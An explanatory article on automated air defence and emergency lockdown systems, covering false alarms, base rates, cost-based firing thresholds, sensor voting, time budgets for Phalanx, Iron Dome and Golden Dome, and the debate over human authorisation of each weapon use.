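# Automated air defence and emergency lockdown: false alarms, missed threats and human authorisation

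## How automatic protective systems detect a threat and respond

An automatic protective system is a set of sensors, software and equipment that detects a danger and starts a protective action, usually within seconds. Warships use such systems against incoming missiles, some airports use them to watch for stray drones, and schools and public buildings use them against gunmen and poisonous air. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

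The people who design, operate and regulate these systems disagree about how much the equipment should do before a person approves. A person may catch a mistake that software would act on, such as taking an airliner on a missile's course for a missile, or a realistic toy for a pistol. But a person needs time, and some threats leave very little. The time budget is the number of seconds between first detection and the last moment at which a response still works. Much of the disagreement is about when waiting for a person does more harm than the errors that person would prevent.

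The clearest example of a system that fires is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past the fleet's other weapons. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx can search, evaluate, track, fire and then check for a kill on its own. Other systems close airspace or divert flights. When a sensor picks up a drone near a runway, departures stop and arriving aircraft go to another airport. In buildings, a gunshot detector in a corridor can set off an alarm and lock the doors, and a gas sensor in an air intake can shut the dampers and stop the fans. People can reverse some of these actions, at some expense, by unlocking a door or reopening a runway, but they cannot recall shells after the gun has fired.

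### From sensor reading to action

Automatic protective systems all get from detection to action in much the same way. Each starts with a sensor reading, such as a radar echo, a sound, a camera frame or a trace of a chemical. A single radar echo gives little information, so air-defence software combines successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and supposed identity. A camera system works from one image or several in a row, and a gunshot detector works from the pattern of a sound.

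The next step is classification, which can use simple rules. Air defences mostly sort objects by path and speed. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx control system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship within a set speed range, and the crew can adjust the limits of that range by hand. These checks don't identify what the object is, so an aircraft flying straight at the ship within that speed range would pass them just as a missile would.

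Operators therefore load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which the software uses to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Missile defences often also include identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. IFF cannot confirm that an aircraft is hostile, because one that does not reply may be a civilian aircraft without the military codes or a friendly one with a broken IFF set. SIPRI notes that close-in guns such as the Phalanx seldom have IFF.

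Gunshot detectors must distinguish shots from similar sounds. In *Active Shooter Gunshot Detection Guide*, an article in the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration, Thomas Connell of the building-equipment maker Johnson Controls describes software that analyses a sound to make this distinction. Some products compare the sound with a library of recorded gunshots. Others check for a second sign, such as the infrared flash at the muzzle or the pressure change from a shock wave.

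Classification produces a score or a set of passed tests, which the software compares with the alarm threshold, the confidence required before the system raises an alarm or acts. In the Phalanx, the threshold consists largely of limits on an object's path and speed, while in a camera system it may be a single number, such as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Once a reading crosses the threshold, the system acts or asks a person for permission to act. If several threats arrive together, the software also has to rank them. A close-in gun generally fires at the most imminent one. Israel's Iron Dome, which can protect a whole city against rockets, estimates where each rocket will land and whether that spot is worth using an interceptor to protect. Even a missile launcher can respond quickly. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for Britain's Rapier. In a building, the system usually sounds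 an alarm, messages occupants and sends live video to the police, and it may also lock doors.

The last step is cancellation. A supervising operator can abort an engagement, and a guard who finds a dropped tray where the system reported a gunshot can call off a lockdown (locking doors and keeping people inside, out of an attacker's reach). Cancellation can also be automatic. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy directive, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to break off or refer back to the operator.

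### What a person can still do

Once the threshold is crossed, a person may or may not have control over the response. Under human authorisation, the system acts only after a person approves. Under human supervision, it acts unless a person stops it. Under fully automatic action, nobody can approve or stop the response in time. Military writers usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, uses the same terms in arguing for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses them slightly more loosely, so that a human "in the loop" has some direct involvement but not necessarily a veto.

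The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further human input. Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of autonomous weapons, designed so that an operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security article, matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised. The official definitions may have changed since, because a White House memorandum that year gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive that contains them.

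These labels describe a system's design, but what a person can do also depends on how much time there is. The clearest example is the active protection system, which intercepts rockets and missiles just before they hit an armoured vehicle. SIPRI identified 17 models, all designed to detect and fire without human involvement because there is far too little time for a person to approve or supervise the shot. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres.

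The crew can still switch the whole device off, which is a limited form of supervision, but they do not control individual shots, so the response to any one missile is fully automatic. Human Rights Watch similarly counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

The same system can also run under different levels of human control. Patriot and Iron Dome, both missile defences, can work under authorisation or supervision, and SIPRI reports that the choice depends on how close the threat is and what else is happening. Crews of ships with the Aegis combat system use its fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Outside air defence, Just Security cites the Altius attack drone, which can carry out an entire mission under supervision, although its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still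 made the final decision to engage.

Pentagon policy makes an exception for some defensive systems that have little time to respond. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they defend an occupied base or a crewed vessel or vehicle against time-critical attacks, or against saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defenders could otherwise handle. The exemption covers firing at objects, such as missiles, but not at people.

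### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A false alarm is a report of a threat where there is none. A miss is a real threat that the system fails to report, or reports too late. Both happen because threats and harmless events can produce similar sensor readings. For example, a slammed door can sound more like a typical gunshot than a muffled gunshot does.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of this overlap, developed around radar in the Second World War (Scurich, 2022). Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with an eye test. In their simplified example, pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as disease will miss some patients and alarm some healthy people. Any cut-off between 10 and 40 produces both kinds of error. Lowering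 it catches more glaucoma but alarms more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse.

An illustration from breast cancer screening shows the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women. The lower threshold doesn't change how well the test distinguishes women with cancer from healthy women.

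Operators trade missed threats against false alarms whenever they change a protective system's sensitivity setting, and they often do so just after something has gone wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that officials at one school raised the sensitivity of their weapon scanners after a missed knife and a stabbing, and that the false alarm rate was then 50%. Operators need better evidence to reduce both kinds of error at once, and they can get it from a more accurate sensor, a longer observation or a second source.

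### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

To judge how far to trust an alarm, a guard needs to know the base rate as well as the system's detection rate and false alarm rate. The base rate is the proportion of things the system examines that are real threats.

In a hypothetical case, a school's cameras make a million observations, one of which shows a real gun. The software detects 95% of guns and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 harmless observations, which would be a respectable specification. The 999,999 harmless observations produce about 100 false alarms, and the gun produces an average of 0.95 real alarms. That is about 105 false alarms for each real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is a little under 1%.

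A million observations is not many, since fifty cameras that each analyse one frame a second make 1.44 million in an eight-hour day. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so in practice the false alarms would come in clumps, and a designer could require a detection to last for several frames, which would delay the response by a few seconds.

Put the same equipment where threats are common and it looks excellent. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one object in ten is hostile, as might happen during a missile barrage. Among 1,000 objects there are 100 hostile ones, of which the system detects 95, and 900 harmless ones, which produce 0.09 of a false alarm. There are now about a thousand real alarms for each false one. Odds make the comparison easier:

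odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,500, in both cases. An alarm therefore raises odds of 1 to 999,999 to about 1 to 105, and odds of 1 to 9 to about 1,056 to 1. When a barrage ends, the base rate can fall sharply within minutes while the settings stay the same.

Confidence scores have the same problem. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how a probability must change when the base rate changes but the two classes otherwise look the same. Suppose developers train a gun detector on pictures, half of which show guns, and it gives an object a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. In a corridor where one picture in a million shows a gun, the same evidence supports odds of about 1 to 10,000. Even if the score was accurate for the training pictures, it would be far too high in the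 corridor unless someone had corrected it.

### When to act: the cost rule

An alarm with a 1% chance of being real may still justify locking a building, because missing a real threat could do much more harm than an unnecessary lockdown.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_F the cost of a false action and C_M the cost of a miss. If the system acts, it errs only when there is no threat, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it holds back, it errs only when the threat is real, and the expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is cheaper when

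p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

act when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Elkan derived the rule in this form. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) scale the two costs to add up to 1, so the best threshold equals the cost of a false positive. In both versions, p must be a calibrated probability, meaning, for example, that about a tenth of the cases scored at 10% turn out to be real. The raw 99% from the corridor camera is not calibrated, so it can't be used as p.

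Suppose that a missed gunman is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary lockdown. This ratio is illustrative, but not absurd when comparing several deaths with an hour of disruption and fright. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The gun alarm above has just under a 1% chance of being real, which is well over the threshold. Under this rule, the doors should be locked even though about 99 lockdowns in 100 would be false. Elkan illustrates the general point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

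If an unidentified aircraft may be an airliner with 200 people aboard, and the ship below has a crew of 200, a wrongful shootdown and a missed attack would be about equally bad, so the threshold for firing is a 50% chance that the aircraft is attacking. If a commander judges a wrongful shootdown nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold rises to 90%. These numbers are again illustrations. If the object might be stray debris instead of an airliner, firing by mistake would waste only ammunition, and a far lower threshold would make sense.

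Swets and colleagues give a version from the radar theory of the 1950s that keeps the base rate in view. Leaving aside the benefits of correct decisions, which they also count, it comes to this: act if the evidence is more likely under a real threat than under a harmless event by a factor greater than

(probability of no threat ÷ probability of a threat) × (C_F ÷ C_M)

For the school, that is 999,999 × 1/1,000, or about 1,000. The factor from an alarm is 9,500, which is greater, so the answer is the same as before.

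The rule's weak point is the values chosen for C_M and C_F. C_M should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If locking the doors averts a tenth of the harm, C_M is 100 times C_F instead of 1,000 times. The threshold then rises to 0.99%, and the same alarm, at 0.94%, falls just short. C_F can change too, and may be higher for the fiftieth false lockdown than for the first if people have stopped obeying. No formula can determine how many frightened children equal one missed attack; Scurich calls the acceptable trade-off between the errors an inherently subjective value judgement.

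Flores and colleagues show that anyone who refuses to choose a ratio but grades a detector by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, is implicitly treating false alarms and missed threats as equally bad. In the school example, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9999% accurate.

The rule can be extended to price a person's time. Suppose that a reviewer stops a fraction q of false actions, and that waiting for the reviewer ruins the response to a fraction d of real threats. Waiting then pays only if

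(1 − p) × q × C_F > p × d × C_M

Suppose a human reviewer stops 90% of false actions. For the school alarm, if a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false lockdown, waiting for the reviewer is worthwhile only if the delay spoils fewer than about 9% of real responses. For an aircraft with an even chance of being hostile, if a miss and a mistaken attack are equally harmful, waiting is worthwhile if the delay spoils fewer than 90% of them. The reviewer's 90% success rate is invented and may be too high, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

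### Requiring two sensors to agree

Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree before the system acts. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of real threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and that their errors are independent. Both sensors then raise a false alarm on 0.01% of harmless events (1% of 1%) and detect about 90% of real threats (95% of 95%). Compared with using one sensor, false alarms fall by a factor of 100, but misses nearly double, from 5% to almost 10%.

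| Rule for raising the alarm | Real threats detected | False alarms among harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 99.75% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Accepting an alarm from either of two sensors reduces missed threats but increases false alarms. Voting among three sensors reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sensor, but three sensors cost more to buy and maintain, and voting can take time that the system may not have.

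This arithmetic assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which is seldom true because real sensors sit in the same corridor and respond to the same events. A firework makes a bang and a flash, so it can cause false alarms in a microphone and an infrared sensor at once. If one in ten of the microphone's false alarms comes from something that always sets off the infrared sensor too, joint false alarms rise from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and adding the second sensor reduces false alarms about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

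Requiring both sound and a flash can also reduce detection. Connell points out that sound travels through walls and around corners, while a flash sensor needs a clear line of sight, so such a system may miss a shot behind a partition. If the flash sensor covered only 60% of the places where someone might fire, and worked perfectly there, joint detection would fall to 57%. Connell works for a company in this business and offers no test data for the related claim that some sound-only detectors do just as well, but the point about walls does not depend on such data.

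Swets and colleagues warn that counting one piece of information twice doubles its weight in the final estimate. This problem arises in both software and control rooms. If two operators read the same wrong identity off the same track on different screens, their reports are only one piece of evidence.

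## The case for letting the machine act first

The main argument for letting a protective system act without approval is that some attacks are over before a person can decide. Patrick Biltgen, a vice president for space AI at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, said in SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), "The human is the weak point in the loop." Whether that is true depends on how much time there is to respond, which is easiest to calculate for a ship.

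### A ship's time budget

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. An antenna 20 metres up can detect a missile 3 metres above the water from about 25 kilometres away. From that distance, a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, reaches the ship in about 83 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second reaches it in about 28 seconds.

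The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. As an illustration, suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away so that the wreckage falls short. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, the radar and software need 5 seconds to form a track and classify it, and checking whether a shot has hit takes 3 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
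|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Detection to the last useful hit, 2 km out | 77 s | 26 s |
| Left for a person, one shot | 69 s | 18 s |
| Left for a person, with time for a second shot | 62 s | 8 s |

An officer facing the slower missile has about a minute, which is enough to check a flight schedule and try the radio. An officer who takes 10 seconds against the faster one can still fire once but has no time for a second shot. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, the delay cuts the chance of stopping the missile from 91% to 70%.

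The rule for valuing a person's time shows when that loss is worth accepting. Suppose that the officer would catch 90% of mistaken engagements, and that a wrongful shootdown and a hit on the ship are equally bad. Waiting lets through an extra 21 of every 100 real missiles, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the track is hostile is below about 81%. If the officer is too hurried to catch more than 20% of mistakes, that threshold drops to about 49%.

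A track at 900 metres per second just above the water would normally be well over either figure. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres per second and thousands of metres up, so the main innocent explanation is a friendly missile. This is a strong argument for automatic fire at sea, because the missiles that leave the least time are also among the easiest to recognise. The slower missile flies at closer to an aircraft's speed, but the crew has time to check it again.

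If four of the fast missiles arrive together and the officer considers them one by one, the officer has only four or five of the 18 seconds for each.

### How the Phalanx uses the last seconds

The Phalanx, as the ship's last defence, has far less time. If it opens fire at about 1.5 kilometres, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is 5 seconds away, and one travelling at 900 is less than 2 seconds away.

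First, a search radar sweeps the sky around the ship. When an object falls within the limits on path and speed, the software passes it to a second radar, which measures its position more precisely while the mount turns the gun towards it. The computer then aims at the place where the missile will be when the shell arrives, because a shell takes about a second to travel a kilometre and even the slower missile moves 300 metres in that time.

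The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. The tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing shells and measures how far the shells are missing by, and the computer corrects the aim. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. At a range of one kilometre, each correction takes about a second to show, so there may be time for only one against a fast missile. When the radar shows that the missile has broken up or is no longer approaching, the gun stops firing and the system resumes searching.

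No person could make those corrections by hand, so the operator mostly works beforehand, setting the limits and choosing the mode. In manual mode the system recommends firing and the operator presses the button. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator orders it to hold while the missile is still several kilometres away. The gun gives no protection if the crew leaves it idle, as happened on the frigate USS Stark in 1987 when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship.

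### How Iron Dome decides which rockets to ignore

Israel's Iron Dome has a different problem. Many of the rockets fired at Israel would hit nothing. An unguided rocket burns its fuel within seconds and then coasts, so its path depends on its position, velocity, gravity and air resistance. The radar measures the rocket's position several times in quick succession, and the control software fits a curve to the readings and extends it to the ground. The software chooses a launcher and plans an interception only if the curve ends in an area that the military has marked for protection, so the battery doesn't fire interceptors at rockets predicted to land in open country.

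Predicting where a rocket will land requires precise measurements. In a simplified case without air resistance, a rocket that leaves the ground at 300 metres per second and 45 degrees lands about 9.2 kilometres away after 43 seconds. A 1% error in the measured speed moves the predicted landing point by about 180 metres, which may be the distance between a field and a block of flats. Tracking the rocket for longer reduces the error but leaves less time to respond. Commanders can instead draw a margin around each town and accept that they will fire some interceptors at rockets that would have landed outside the town.

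The software has already sorted the rockets by the time an operator approves or cancels a launch, and a person with half a minute and a dozen tracks on the screen can hardly redo the calculation. Automatic sorting is easy to defend here because a mistaken launch usually wastes only an interceptor. Ignoring a rocket that then hits a house is a more serious error, but operators cannot easily detect that error either.

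Iron Dome's record is less useful for judging larger shields. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* gives its claimed success rate against short-range weapons as about 80% to 90%, and argues that this is no evidence that a national shield would work. Stopping nine rockets in ten saves many lives, but the same rate against nuclear missiles may still mean losing a city.

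### The argument over Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered Golden Dome, a planned shield for the whole United States against drones and ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with some of its interceptors in orbit. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that only command systems that decide without human input can defend the country against massed missiles and hypersonic salvos. She bases this on the time available to respond (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

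Another argument for automation is the number of missiles in a large attack. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes an attendee who expected the shield to face dozens or hundreds of Russian or Chinese missiles instead of a handful from North Korea or Iran, and thought that AI could sort through them "much, much faster than a human can." Assigning interceptors to that many missiles involves more options than any staff could compare. Even with ten incoming missiles and twenty interceptors, there are about 670 billion ways to give each missile its own interceptor.

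But that is an argument for letting a computer do the matching. A person can still decide once, for the whole attack, whether to open fire, and the computer can then assign every shot. Porter's term, "battle management", covers both jobs, but the case for automating the matching is much stronger than the case for automating the decision to fire.

Some of Porter's allies in industry ask for less than she does. Biltgen said a "full auto mode" may be necessary in some scenarios, provided it passes proper verification and validation. Dan Wald, who directs AI at the same company, told a missile defence conference that people could move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", with software recommending intercepts and a crew of two replacing a dozen. Booz Allen sells AI to the Pentagon, so both men have an interest in the argument, though that does not affect the arithmetic.

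### Thirty seconds to decide

The best public figures on that arithmetic come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a small attack by North Korean intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Part of it covers the boost phase, the three to five minutes when a missile's engines burn. During boost, the missile has a bright plume and has not yet released its warhead or any decoys. An interceptor in orbit can reach the missile in that time only if the interceptor is already nearby, so a defender needs a great many of them.

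The study assumes that sensors can detect a solid-fuel missile with confidence 30 seconds after launch and that computers need another 15 seconds to work out where to aim. The first interceptor can leave at 45 seconds, and the last useful hit comes at about 165 seconds. For a slower-burning liquid-fuel missile, detection comes at 45 seconds, the first interceptor can leave at 65, and the last useful hit comes at 285. The study then compares fleets that fire almost automatically with fleets that allow 30 seconds to decide.

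| Attack | Interceptors needed, no time to decide | Interceptors needed, 30 s to decide | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

The same half-minute delay matters far more against solid-fuel missiles because it takes up a larger share of the available time. It cuts an interceptor's flying time from at most 120 seconds to 90, compared with a cut from 220 seconds to 190 against liquid-fuel missiles. The area an interceptor can cover is roughly proportional to the square of its flying time, so a defender who waits needs many more interceptors against solid-fuel missiles.

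At the study's prices, the 1,500 extra interceptors needed against ten liquid-fuel missiles would cost about $30 billion to $50 billion, although, according to the study, cheaper launches could cut the cost of such fleets by a factor of ten or more. The study also predicts that US defences against ICBMs will remain weak for the next 15 years, even with automatic firing.

So far this favours Porter, but the half-minute allows time for tracking the rocket as well as for human deliberation. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, estimates in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a conference talk, that after the 45 seconds a defence would usually need another 30 or more to establish that the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory. A faster computer cannot shorten that wait, because the rocket has not yet flown far enough to show where it is going. An automatic system that fires at 45 seconds therefore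 saves time by acting on weaker evidence.

An orbital defence differs from the Phalanx in how likely the objects it detects are to be weapons. A fast object skimming the sea towards a warship almost certainly is one, but in peacetime a large rocket climbing from the ground is almost certainly a satellite launch or a test. Launch sites and advance notices help to distinguish these from attacks, but a mobile launcher or an unannounced test can still leave doubt.

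The time pressure also comes partly from the choice to attack missiles during boost. After the engines stop, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives a person ample time to approve a shot. Defenders want to shoot earlier because decoys can coast alongside the warhead, and the study found no reliable way to counter them. The claim that there is no time for a human is accurate for Golden Dome's boost-phase layer, but it holds for later layers only if so many weapons arrive that people cannot keep up.

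### What officials have said about the human role

Public statements by the officials building Golden Dome do not go as far as Porter. At an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026, the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards increasing automation as the threat accelerates. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) object that Guetlein described an adjustable level of automation without settling who adjusts it. They ask who declares that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns what changes the setting. They still support the programme and agree that people cannot approve each shot in a large attack.

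Guetlein's sliding scale fits the cost rule, since an ambiguous track is more likely to be hostile in a war than in peacetime. It works least well against a surprise attack, which would start while the system was on its peacetime setting. The government also has to choose the size of the fleet long before any attack. On the physicists' figures, a fleet of 1,600 could catch one solid-fuel missile if it fired automatically, but would have gaps if it first waited half a minute for a person to authorise firing. The government would have to buy the larger fleet, accept the gaps, or leave the orbital layer on automatic in peacetime.

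Congress has not pressed the matter in public. At an April 2026 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Guetlein said he planned to network, layer and "automate" the country's defences and have a working capability by the summer of 2028. Senators asked him about cost, deterrence and jamming, but not about who or what would decide to fire.

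In February, a Golden Dome official described an AI-powered command network that would coordinate sensors and interceptors in near-real time, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform* (2026). In August, DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the programme's first large-scale tests checked command software and the links from sensors to weapons. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contracts awarded so far and found none for the rule that connects a sensor to a weapon, or for testing it.

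### When a needless response is better than none

Supporters of automatic action also argue that missing a real threat can do more harm than responding to a false alarm. When software at a Florida school mistook a clarinet for a gun in 2025, the company that sold it defended the alarm by saying that sending the police was better than not sending them. The difference in harm supports that limited claim, since even an alarm that is probably false can justify a response.

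Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, used a similar argument at the April hearing to defend Golden Dome's price: "The cost of failing to defend our homeland would be infinitely greater." This is ordinary rhetoric for justifying spending, but it would be disastrous as a rule for firing. Under the cost rule, an infinite cost for a miss lowers the threshold to zero, so the system should fire at every rocket it detects, including those carrying astronauts.

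The argument therefore works only when someone has realistically estimated the harm of responding to a false alarm. A needless warning siren does little harm. An orbital interceptor fired needlessly could do enormous harm, because it might destroy a Russian test missile, and Moscow might treat that as an act of war. A needless school lockdown falls in between, and the harm depends on whether armed police arrive expecting a gunman.

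### How much time can a defender buy?

Earlier detection adds the most warning time at sea. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship can detect a sea-skimmer from about 230 kilometres instead of 25, if it can distinguish the missile's echo from those of the waves. The 900-metre-per-second missile is then more than four minutes away, and the slower one nearly 13. The crew can use those minutes to decide, even if the ship's own weapons cannot yet reach the target. A ship that has no air cover or is attacked from close range still has only 28 seconds against the faster missile.

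Sensors can help less against a missile in its boost phase, because there is no plume to detect before launch. Better satellites might cut a few seconds from the 30 seconds that detection takes. Intelligence can help more. If analysts have watched a missile unit prepare to fire, the commander starts with a higher estimate of the threat and needs less evidence from the first seconds of flight. Pentagon slides obtained by Defense One list this kind of pre-launch intelligence collection among Golden Dome's intended features.

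Advance approval to fire saves the minutes that a call to headquarters would take. Retired Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler, who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued for pushing firing authority down to the lowest level possible in *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS. Some threats appear without warning, and he said crews must then be able to act at once. The person at the console still has to decide whether to fire.

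Writing the rule beforehand can remove even that step, as when crews of Aegis ships and Patriot batteries select a more automatic mode. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds, without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is a good model for warnings, where a mistake sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, but less of a precedent for weapons.

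Automating other steps can give a person more time to decide. At a 2025 forum recorded in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland*, a speaker told Guetlein that his job was to give the president more time and more options. In the ship example, if software cuts tracking from 5 seconds to 2, the officer gains 3 seconds without giving up any authority. The Army seems to be starting with these other steps. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that the Army's first step towards more autonomy would be to define what operators do at each terminal.

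A designer could also have the system fire first and let a person call off the shot. An interceptor launched at 45 seconds may fly for up to two minutes before it reaches a solid-fuel missile, and the extra evidence Lamb describes would come in during that time. The person would then supervise the shot instead of authorising it, and the fleet would not have to grow. But each cancelled shot would use up an interceptor and leave thinner cover until others moved into place, which the physicists estimate would take about 200 seconds. Other countries would also see an American weapon fired in orbit before anyone had decided to use it.

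### Fast systems also make mistakes fast

The obvious objection is that a system that acts within a second can do harm before anyone can stop it. If a Phalanx opens fire on the wrong object, it may fire 150 rounds in the two seconds an alert operator takes to stop it. Copies of the same software will also make the same mistake on the same evidence, so one bad rule could affect every interceptor in range. Lamb warns that heavy automation and very short decision times would raise the risk of firing by mistake.

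The usual answer is Biltgen's condition that fully automatic operation must pass verification and validation. This is reasonable for the Phalanx, because the navy can fly target drones at the gun, send aircraft past it and count the errors. Testing is much harder when the dangerous cases are rare. If a system handles n harmless events without a false firing, engineers can be 95% confident only that its false-firing rate is below about 3/n.

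The world makes roughly 300 orbital launches a year. If Golden Dome's software monitored all of them for a year with its weapons disconnected and never issued a command to fire, that would show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 1% per launch. That rate would still allow up to three wrongful interceptions a year. Showing that the error rate was below one in 10,000 would require monitoring 30,000 launches, which would take a century at the present pace. Simulations can add more cases, but only of the kinds that engineers have thought of.

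## The case for requiring a person to authorise each action

The strictest safeguard against fast mistakes is to require a person to review and approve each use of a weapon before it fires. Even the best-known campaigners seldom ask for this in every case. They press hardest for it when the target is a human being, and governments support it most widely when the weapon is nuclear. Most of these campaigners would accept a looser rule for a ship's gun firing at a missile.

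### What a person adds

A person can use evidence that no sensor collects. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, compares a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender with one about to shoulder it and attack. The two movements may produce similar sensor readings, but the law forbids shooting the first soldier. A weapon set to attack a type of utility truck that enemy troops have borrowed may also hit trucks of that type carrying fleeing civilians.

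In air defence, the missing context is more likely to be a flight plan, a radio call or the knowledge that no war has started. Programmers and operators can give the software some of this in advance, such as civilian flight paths, but only the kinds they thought of. Under the cost rule, waiting for a person is most worthwhile when that person can find out something the software doesn't know, and an officer with eight seconds to respond to a fast sea-skimming missile can find out very little.

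Supporters also cite international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. One treaty assigns some of those precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. It also counts violence in defence as an attack, so shooting at an incoming aircraft falls under the same rules. The ICRC concludes that software may do technical tasks but a person must judge whether an attack is lawful.

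On the ICRC's reading, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. That person must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. A captain who puts a gun on automatic for ten minutes in an empty sea can plausibly meet that test. A commander who sends an armed drone to search a city for targets for a day almost certainly can't, because nobody can foresee everything the drone might meet. Approving each strike would let the commander meet the test, but so would a much smaller area and a much shorter flight, so the test does not quite amount to a duty to approve every shot.

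If an officer must approve each strike, a court at least has someone who saw the target and chose to fire. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that the makers and users of fully autonomous weapons could escape responsibility for unlawful killings, as Common Dreams (2015) reported. Most war crimes require intent, which a commander who did not expect a particular strike may not have had. The programmer is even further removed from the strike.

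The ICRC is less worried that the law will have nobody to hold responsible, because a person always decides to activate the weapon and remains accountable for that decision. The disagreement is about whether that accountability is enough when the weapon causes harm nobody could have foreseen. Requiring approval helps only if the officer has a real chance to refuse. An officer with four seconds to decide and a single screen showing wrong information is a poor safeguard, even if they are easy to blame afterwards.

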